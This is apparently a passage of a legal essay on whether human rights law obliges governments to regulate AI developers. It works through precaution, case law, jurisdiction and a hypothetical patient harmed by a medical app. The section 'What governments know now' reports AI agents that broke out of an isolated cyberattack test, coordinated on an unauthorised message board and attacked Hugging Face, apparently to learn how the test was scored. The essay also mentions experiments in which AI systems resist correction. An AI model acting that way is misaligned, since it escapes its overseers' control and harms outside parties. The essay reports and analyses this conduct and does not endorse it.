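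Estimates of catastrophic risk from AI do not help much. In one of the surveys in the article, about 36% of language technology researchers agreed in 2022 that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war, but the survey did not measure how likely they thought this was. In a forecasting tournament the same year, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity by 2100 at 3%, while the median for forecasters with excellent records on other subjects was about 0.4%. These estimates are old, given how quickly AI has improved since, and there is no record of such extinctions to check them against.

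### How much evidence should a catastrophe require?

One answer is that a court should require less evidence when the possible harm is greater. A 0.4% chance of losing eight billion people amounts to an expected loss of 32 million lives. Even if the true chance were a tenth of that, the expected loss would be 3.2 million lives, and few governments would ignore an industrial danger that large. Irreversibility strengthens the argument, because a government can later relax rules it adopted too early but may be unable to recover from a catastrophe it failed to prevent.

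The arithmetic is persuasive only if the starting probability has some basis. Otherwise, anyone could invent a threat to eight billion people and demand action because nobody can prove it impossible. The phrase "plausible indications" is useful here because it requires some reason to believe in the danger before its size is considered. Experiments in which AI systems resist correction would count as such a reason, but a thought experiment about a machine that turns the world into paper clips would not, at least by itself.

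A different objection is that caution can also lead to deaths. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle is paralysing, because regulation and inaction both carry risks. If AI could help find a malaria vaccine five years sooner, delaying AI development would mean the deaths of people who might have lived. The UN Human Rights Committee lists malaria among the dangers to life that States should address, so a government could also cite the right to life to support faster development.

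John McGinnis, a law professor, similarly opposes regulating AI for this purpose until governments know more, because the benefits are certain and the danger is not. Druzin and colleagues reply that Sunstein accepts precaution for catastrophes that nobody can assign a probability to. Sunstein calls this the "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" and would have regulators choose the cheapest measures that work.

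The objection is strongest against a long ban on advanced AI, because people could die of malaria before the delayed vaccine arrived. It is much weaker against a rule requiring developers to report when their systems break out of a test, which would hardly delay any vaccine. McGinnis's advice to wait for more knowledge supports such a rule, because governments will not learn much if nobody has to report to them.

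### What governments know now

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored, rather than stealing the answers.

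OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*Los Angeles Times*, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). No court has yet ruled on the allegation.

The incident makes part of the argument about loss of control much less speculative. Hundreds of agents got around their developer's limits, worked together and attacked an outside company without being told to. But nobody died, and METR's findings do not suggest that the agents sought power or that people could no longer stop them. A government can no longer dismiss an attack by uncontrolled agents as science fiction, though it cannot fairly treat this incident as proof that AI will destroy humanity.

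Suppose that next year agents in a similar test break into a hospital's computers, and patients die because doctors cannot see their records. If the government had learned of the Hugging Face attack and still let developers run such tests without any outside check, the families would have a fairly strong case, because the same kind of failure had already happened with less harm. They would not need to estimate the probability of human extinction. *General comment No. 36* would also help them because it mentions cyberattacks.

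Official statements are also evidence that a State knew of a risk. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States, China and the United Kingdom, recognised that the most advanced AI models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Two months earlier, Druzin and colleagues note, the British Deputy Prime Minister had told the UN General Assembly that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A British government would find it awkward to argue later that nobody had foreseen the danger, but a claimant would still have to show what the government should have done about it.

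Company leaders have issued warnings too. On 12 November 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, the plaintiffs rely on California's law against unfair business practices and cite the leaders' statements that the technology could threaten humanity.

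The suit is against companies under state law, so it will not settle what human rights treaties require of governments. The warnings could still matter in a treaty case, because the people who gave them know more about the models than almost anyone outside their companies, and warning that their own product may be deadly seems unlikely to help sell it. Some critics think it does help, because it makes the product sound powerful and may encourage rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Either way, the warnings are much less specific than the experts' report on the rubbish tip at Ümraniye, which identified particular defects at one site.

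### When people misuse the model

A group could also cause a catastrophe by using an AI model to make a biological weapon, but courts would not have to speculate about the AI's goals. Governments already know that some people will commit mass murder if they can. In 1995, members of the Aum Shinrikyo cult killed 13 people by releasing nerve gas on the Tokyo underground, without any help from AI. The UN Human Rights Committee says States must take all necessary measures to keep weapons of mass destruction away from private groups, and must protect people against foreseen attacks by terrorists.

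In *Tagayeva v. Russia* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights considered the siege of a school in Beslan, where terrorists took more than 1,000 hostages in September 2004 and over 330 people died. The authorities had known at least several days in advance that an attack on a school in the area was likely around the first day of term. They neither stopped the attackers on their way nor warned the school. The Court found that Russia had violated the right to life, although the authorities had not known exactly which school was the target.

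A Finnish case deals more directly with dangerous tools. In September 2008, police in Kauhajoki interviewed a student who had posted videos of himself shooting, but let him keep his licensed pistol. The next day he killed ten people at his college. In *Kotilainen v. Finland* (2020), the Court accepted that the police had no reason to expect an attack, so the families could not rely on the *Osman* test, which concerns real and immediate risks. It still found that Finland had violated the right to life. Because firearms are so dangerous, the Court held, the State owed a special duty of diligence, and taking the pistol away while there were doubts about its owner would have been a reasonable precaution.

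Suppose a government institute finds that a new model can guide someone with little training through the steps of making a deadly virus. The State would not know who might ask for that help, or when. *Kotilainen* suggests that the State could still have a duty to act, because the ability is dangerous in itself and someone has told the authorities about it. The State could order the developer to block those answers, or to remove the ability before publishing the weights if it planned to publish them.

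The developer would point out that a pistol has few uses, while biologists may need the same model to develop vaccines. The Finnish police were also dealing with a particular man and a particular gun. These differences favor a narrow order, perhaps with access for approved laboratories, over a ban on the model, but they do not justify leaving the virus instructions available to everyone while the government waits for the first attack.

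## Where would a claim about a private developer fail?

A human rights court decides whether a government owed the claimant anything before it asks whether that government should have controlled an AI developer. Under Article 1 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a State must secure the rights of people within its jurisdiction, which usually means on its territory. Most people who use a general-purpose model live outside the country where the developer trained it, so their claims against that country could fail at this first step.

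### Control over a person or over a source of harm

Six young people from Portugal asked the European Court of Human Rights to hold 33 States responsible for climate change. Portugal owed them rights under the European Convention on Human Rights because they lived there. To hold the other States responsible, they argued that a State has jurisdiction over people abroad if it controls their "Convention interests", such as their health, by allowing emissions that damage those interests.

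The Court rejected this argument in *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others* (2024). A State has jurisdiction abroad mainly when it effectively controls an area, usually through its army, or when its agents have authority or control over a particular person, for example after an arrest. The judges accepted that governments have ultimate control over private activities that cause emissions on their territory, and that those emissions hurt people elsewhere. But they reasoned that if this were enough for jurisdiction, almost anyone in the world could bring a case against any State party, and the Convention would become "a global climate-change treaty". Neither the gravity of the harm nor the applicants' EU citizenship changed the result.

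The same rule would protect the home State of a European developer. If a model made by Mistral in Paris injured someone in Lisbon, France's power to regulate Mistral would not be enough to give France obligations to that person under the Convention.

One of the Court's reasons applies less well to AI. The Court observed that greenhouse gases come from basic human activities and cannot generally be traced to specific installations. The leading AI models, by contrast, are trained by a few companies at known sites, so a claimant could argue that the responsible State is easy to identify. But the people affected by a model are as scattered as the victims of climate change, so the Court's concern about an unlimited number of claimants would remain.

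The Inter-American Court of Human Rights had taken a different approach in its Advisory Opinion OC-23/17 (2017). Colombia had asked about large construction projects that might damage the Caribbean Sea and harm the people who depend on it. The Court reasoned that the State where an activity takes place has effective control over it and can prevent harm across the border. People abroad come within that State's jurisdiction if there is a causal link between the activity and a violation of their rights. The Court emphasises in its own summary that such jurisdiction is exceptional.

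Under that approach, a patient in Peru injured by a Brazilian company's model could try to bring a complaint against Brazil. She would have to persuade the judges to extend the opinion beyond the environment. States have long accepted that they must not let activities on their territory seriously pollute neighbouring States, but there is no equally established rule about software. The reasoning still fits her case well, because Brazil could order the company to retrain the model, while Peru could only restrict its sale.

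The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child adopted much the same test in 2021, in a climate complaint by Greta Thunberg and other children. The Strasbourg judges considered both precedents but said they rest on a different notion of jurisdiction. Verfassungsblog's *States' Extraterritorial Jurisdiction for Climate-Related Impacts* (2024) finds the Strasbourg ruling consistent with earlier cases but says it exposes a gap in protection. Columbia Law School's *On the Duarte Agostinho Decision* (2024) argues that the result was not inevitable, because the Court normally dismisses hopeless cases by a summary procedure instead of sending them to its Grand Chamber. That is fair, but 17 judges have considered the claimants' argument at length and rejected it, so another claimant is unlikely to succeed with it soon.

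The choice between the two tests has little practical effect for American developers. The Inter-American Court's test could make the United States responsible for harm that a Californian company's model causes to a patient in Peru, but the United States never ratified the American Convention. The court's jurisdiction covers 20 Latin American and Caribbean countries, according to Reuters' *Latin America court calls for unified climate action as legal fights mount* (2025).

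### What the United States has accepted

The United States ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992, but declared that its main articles are not "self-executing". People therefore cannot rely on them in an American court unless Congress passes a law to give them effect, which it has not done.

The United States also maintains that the Covenant does not protect people outside its territory. The UN Human Rights Committee's *Concluding observations on the fifth periodic report* (2023) criticised this position and urged the government to accept that the Covenant can apply abroad in some circumstances. Under the Committee's 2018 general comment on the right to life, States must regulate companies based in their territory if the companies' activities have a direct and reasonably foreseeable impact on the lives of people elsewhere. On that view, the United States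 already has this duty toward people abroad whose lives American models endanger.

But they cannot complain to the Committee about a breach of that duty, because the United States has not joined the United Nations' *Optional Protocol to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights*. The protocol has 116 parties, including France and Germany.

The United States is also withdrawing from political scrutiny by other UN members, who periodically review each other's human rights records and make recommendations. Xinhua's *U.S. skips UN human rights review for second time* (2026) reports that the American seat was empty at the country's own review on 10 November 2026, for the second year running, and that no other member has ever fully boycotted the process. The Human Rights Council postponed the review to January 2027. A State Department spokesperson had called the Council "irredeemable",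 according to CBS News' *U.S. set to become first nation to refuse a U.N. Human Rights* (2026). The review could not have compensated anyone, but a government that refuses to attend it is unlikely to accept individual complaints.

### Joshua DeShaney

American law does not fill this gap, even for Americans. In the early 1980s, social workers in Winnebago County, Wisconsin, received several reports that Joshua DeShaney's father was beating him. A caseworker visited the home regularly and recorded suspicious injuries, but left Joshua with his father. In March 1984 the father beat Joshua, who was four, so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage.

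In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the US Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the county had not violated Joshua's constitutional rights. The majority said that due process limits what the State may do to people but does not generally require the State to protect them from each other. The main exception is for people in the State's custody, such as prisoners, because the State has taken away their ability to look after themselves. The European Court of Human Rights reached the opposite result in *E. and Others v. the United Kingdom*, where social workers had also failed to protect children.

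The state action doctrine rules out most constitutional claims against a private developer. Under *DeShaney*, an American harmed by a model normally also has no constitutional claim against the government for failing to regulate the developer. Congress and the states may regulate developers, but the federal Constitution does not require them to.

In 2011 the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights upheld a similar complaint against the United States. Jessica Lenahan's estranged husband had taken their three daughters in 1999, in breach of a restraining order. She repeatedly asked the police in Castle Rock, Colorado, to find him, but they did little, and the girls died. The Supreme Court rejected her constitutional claim in 2005. The Commission, which can examine petitions against the United States under a 1948 declaration, found that the authorities had failed to act with due diligence.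 Someone injured by an AI model could also petition the Commission, but a successful petition would lead to a recommendation, which the United States does not regard as binding.

### Regulating the market instead of the laboratory

In *Duarte Agostinho*, the European Court of Human Rights denied that its ruling left people unprotected, because each State must still answer to its own residents for its own share of the problem. Portugal has no power to inspect a laboratory in San Francisco, but it can help decide what companies may sell in Portugal. The claimant's own State is therefore the most promising one to sue, and its most useful power is its control over the market.

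A data protection authority can act quickly. At the end of March 2023, Italy's authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable there. It restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy information, an age check and a way for people to object to their data being used for training.

The EU has more bargaining power than Italy alone because few large developers can afford to lose all their EU customers. Under the AI Act, most developers based outside the EU must appoint a representative there before they sell a general-purpose model in the EU. This gives the regulator someone to contact, although the people who can change the model may still be in California. The Act also covers some foreign companies that use an AI system elsewhere if its output is used in the EU.

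But controlling sales does not prevent every harm. Suppose a fraudster outside Europe uses an American model to imitate the voice of a French pensioner's grandson and empties the pensioner's bank account. The pensioner never bought the model, and removing it from sale in France would not have protected him. France can improve its banks' security checks and ask other countries to help find the fraudster, but it has little influence over which customers the developer serves elsewhere.

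A government also cannot use market access to control a model that the developer keeps for its own research. If agents built on such a model escape during a test and attack a hospital in Lyon, France may never have had a chance to set conditions on the model. Druzin and colleagues call the danger from advanced AI "transnational". The country most able to prevent the harm may therefore have no enforceable duty to the foreigners at risk, while the countries that do have a duty to them may have little power to protect them.

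A small country also risks losing the service. If Malta alone demanded six months of tests, a developer might stop selling there, which would hurt people who relied on the model for work or study. Larger markets face political pressure, as in August 2025, when President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American technology companies. A court could consider these consequences when deciding what was reasonable, but a threatened tariff would be a poor reason to ignore a known danger to life.

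### How much will judges leave to the government?

Even if a claimant proves that her government did too little about a dangerous model, the judges are unlikely to order a limit on the computing power used for training, a particular test or a complete ban. The margin of appreciation leaves the choice of measures largely to the government.

*Hatton v. the United Kingdom* (2003) concerned people who could not sleep because of night flights at Heathrow. The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the noise could affect their private lives. It found no violation of Article 8 because the government had studied the problem, limited the noise and weighed the residents' sleep against the flights' economic value. The judges would not choose a different number of flights themselves.

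Judges would have even less to guide them on a computing limit. California's safety law starts at ten times the EU's threshold, and nothing in the right to life shows which threshold is better. A government could also reduce the same danger through licences, inspections or strict liability. Finding that it did too little does not by itself show which measure it should have chosen, and elected politicians can usually compare the costs better than judges can.

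The Court can still give instructions about how a government must work. In *Cannavacciuolo*, it found that Italy had neglected the burning waste near Naples and gave the country two years to draw up a comprehensive strategy, establish independent monitoring and create a public information platform. The equivalent in an AI case would be an order to set up a regulator that can test models, using tests it chooses itself, and publish the results.

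According to the Council of Europe, States can expect some latitude in regulating AI companies, but that latitude could shrink considerably if an AI system poses serious risks to human rights. It is also narrower for especially intimate parts of private life. If a few people bear a heavy burden for everyone else's benefit, the State must justify that burden with "detailed and rigorous data". The Council takes this rule from *Dubetska v. Ukraine* (2011), in which families had lived for years beside a coal-processing factory and a mine's waste heap while the authorities neither moved them nor dealt with the pollution.

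A government with this narrower latitude will find it harder to justify inaction, but it can usually still choose the remedy. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the Court left Switzerland less freedom over whether to set serious climate targets than over how to meet them. Sometimes the State must take a particular kind of measure. In *X and Y v. the Netherlands*, the Court held that a claim for damages was not enough and that the State had to make prosecution possible. If a model kept recommending lethal doses and the developer refused to correct it, judges might likewise conclude that the State had to stop those answers, even if they left the method to the regulator.

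### Developers have rights too

Nobody can bring a complaint against OpenAI to the European Court of Human Rights, although OpenAI can bring one against France. Companies can rely on the right to freedom of expression in the European Convention on Human Rights, and the Convention's first protocol expressly protects the property of every "natural or legal person". An American company can complain when a European State regulates it, because the State is then exercising authority over the company.

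Article 16 of the EU Charter also protects the freedom to conduct a business. The Court of Justice relied on this freedom in *Scarlet Extended* (2011), when it ruled that a Belgian court could not order an internet provider to filter all its customers' traffic for pirated music, permanently and at the provider's expense. The Court of Justice also referred to customers' privacy and their freedom to receive information. A developer could cite the case against a law that required it to monitor every conversation. But the freedom gives fairly weak protection against narrower rules. In *Sky Österreich* (2013), the Court of Justice upheld a law that required a broadcaster with exclusive football rights to let other channels show short extracts for almost nothing. It said legislators may limit business freedom in many ways in the public interest.

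American developers have stronger constitutional arguments at home, and xAI is testing them against a 2024 California law on training data. The law applies to generative AI that Californians can use. Since January 2026, it has required developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data covering twelve listed topics, as Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) explains. xAI sued the state's attorney general in December 2025, arguing that the law takes its property and forces it to speak, which the First Amendment restricts. According to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and said its datasets are valuable because competitors cannot see them.

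In March 2026 a federal judge in Los Angeles refused to block the law while the case continues, finding that xAI had not yet shown it was likely to win, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). The company appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November. It had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). The law therefore remains in force, but no court has finally decided whether it is constitutional.

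On the free speech objection, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public needs greater transparency into how generative AI systems are built* argues that governments need substantial leeway to require accurate, useful information about commercial products. xAI can cite a 2024 ruling in which the same appeals court sided with its sister company X against another California law. That law made social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and disinformation. But those reports required companies to express views on controversial subjects, whereas a description of datasets is mostly factual. California has the better argument, as long as developers do not have to judge their own data in the summaries.

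The property claim is harder to assess because it depends on how much detail the summaries must contain. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), by CAIDP, an American group that campaigns on AI policy, objects that xAI obtained much of this material from other people and now claims it as its own secret. The objection has moral force but does not entirely answer the claim, because a company's selection of public material can be a legitimate secret. A better reply is that a general summary need not reveal that selection. CAIDP adds that Anthropic and OpenAI are already working to comply, which suggests that the law does not make business impossible.

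Even if xAI wins, the EU AI Act requires it to publish a summary of training content for any general-purpose model it sells in Europe. People in California could read that summary too, so the European rule could partly replace an American law that the courts had struck down.

Developers' free speech arguments are stronger against a law that dictates a model's answers, but courts have not settled whether those answers count as the developer's speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a mother's suit over her son's suicide, declined to hold at that early stage that a chatbot's answers did. A developer could resist censorship without winning that point, because its users' right to receive information would also be at stake. But a rule that requires the developer to test for dangerous medical advice barely affects that right.

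### A patient in Lyon

Suppose that in 2027 a retired teacher in Lyon uses a health app that a Munich company built on a general-purpose model. The model's developer trained it in California. The app misreads a French abbreviation on his prescription and tells him to take four times the correct dose of a blood-thinning drug. He has a brain haemorrhage and survives, but can no longer live alone. The developer's tests had shown that the model often misread French prescriptions, but the developer had not told its customers.

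France owes a claimant who lives there the rights in the European Convention on Human Rights, and the right to life can cover an injury that nearly kills him. He must go through the French courts before he applies to the European Court of Human Rights. In the climate case Duarte Agostinho, the Portuguese applicants lost against their own government because they had not gone through the Portuguese courts first, and the judges said that mere doubts about the chances of success were no excuse.

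He then needs evidence that French authorities knew, or should have known, of the danger. If hospitals had reported six similar overdoses to the health products agency and the agency had done nothing, he would have a reasonable claim that the authorities failed to warn patients or act against the app. If his was the first case, he would probably lose.

A complaint about the model itself is harder to bring against France. Under the AI Act, only the European Commission can enforce the duties of developers of general-purpose models, so France could say it had no power to act. The EU has not joined the European Convention, so he cannot sue the Commission in Strasbourg. He can argue that France remains responsible for powers it has transferred to the EU. But since *Bosphorus v. Ireland* (2005), the Strasbourg court has presumed that a State respects the Convention when it carries out EU obligations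 that leave it no choice, unless the EU's protection of rights was manifestly deficient. He could seek damages from the EU in its own courts in Luxembourg, but he would have to prove a sufficiently serious breach of a rule meant to protect people like him. A regulator's decision not to test one model for French abbreviations would seldom be such a breach.

He might also blame Germany for failing to supervise the company in Munich. Under *Duarte Agostinho*, that claim would almost certainly fail in Strasbourg, because he was in France and no German official had any control over him. He would have a better chance before the UN Human Rights Committee, which takes the view that States must regulate companies whose activities foreseeably endanger lives abroad. Germany has accepted the Committee's complaints procedure, but its reservation excludes matters that another international body has already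 considered, so he should not take the same complaint to Strasbourg first. If the Committee agreed with him, its views would not bind Germany.

A claim by a man in Lyon against the United States would fail almost at once. The United States is not a party to the European Convention, and he cannot bring a complaint against it to the Committee. French courts would generally grant it immunity for its decisions about regulation. In an American court, *DeShaney* would rule out a constitutional claim, and the federal law that allows some negligence suits against the government excludes policy choices of this kind. He could petition the Inter-American Commission, but would first have to persuade it that he was within American jurisdiction despite being in Lyon.

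He cannot bring a human rights complaint against the developer in Strasbourg either, and since *Cisco* he could not sue in America under the Alien Tort Statute. He could sue the developer for negligence in California, but the developer might ask the judge to send the case to France, where the injury happened and most of the medical evidence is.

A French court would probably hear an ordinary claim against the developer, because he was injured in France. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, the maker of a defective component can be liable as well as the maker of the finished product, and a model inside an app can count as a component. The developer would escape liability if the app's design had caused the error, but the developer's own test results suggest the model caused it. If he won, he could enforce the judgment against the developer's money or property anywhere in the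 EU, such as any shares it owned directly in an Irish subsidiary. If it had none there, he would have to ask a court in California to recognise the judgment, which California law often allows when the foreign court had a proper basis for hearing the case.

The company in Munich is his best defendant. He can sue it in France, normally under French law, and the judgment will be enforceable in Germany. The directive makes it liable for a defective app even if it was not negligent. If he presents a plausible claim, the judge can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume that the app was defective or caused the injury if the technology makes this excessively difficult to prove. The company cannot avoid liability to him by blaming the developer, though it may recover some of the money from the developer afterwards.

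Winning that claim would weaken his case against France. Nobody meant to hurt him, so the Strasbourg court might well accept compensation through the civil courts as a sufficient response. He would have more reason to return to the claim against France if the company in Munich went bankrupt without insurance and he could not recover damages from the developer either. Even then, he would have to show that the French authorities had failed to do something they reasonably could have done.
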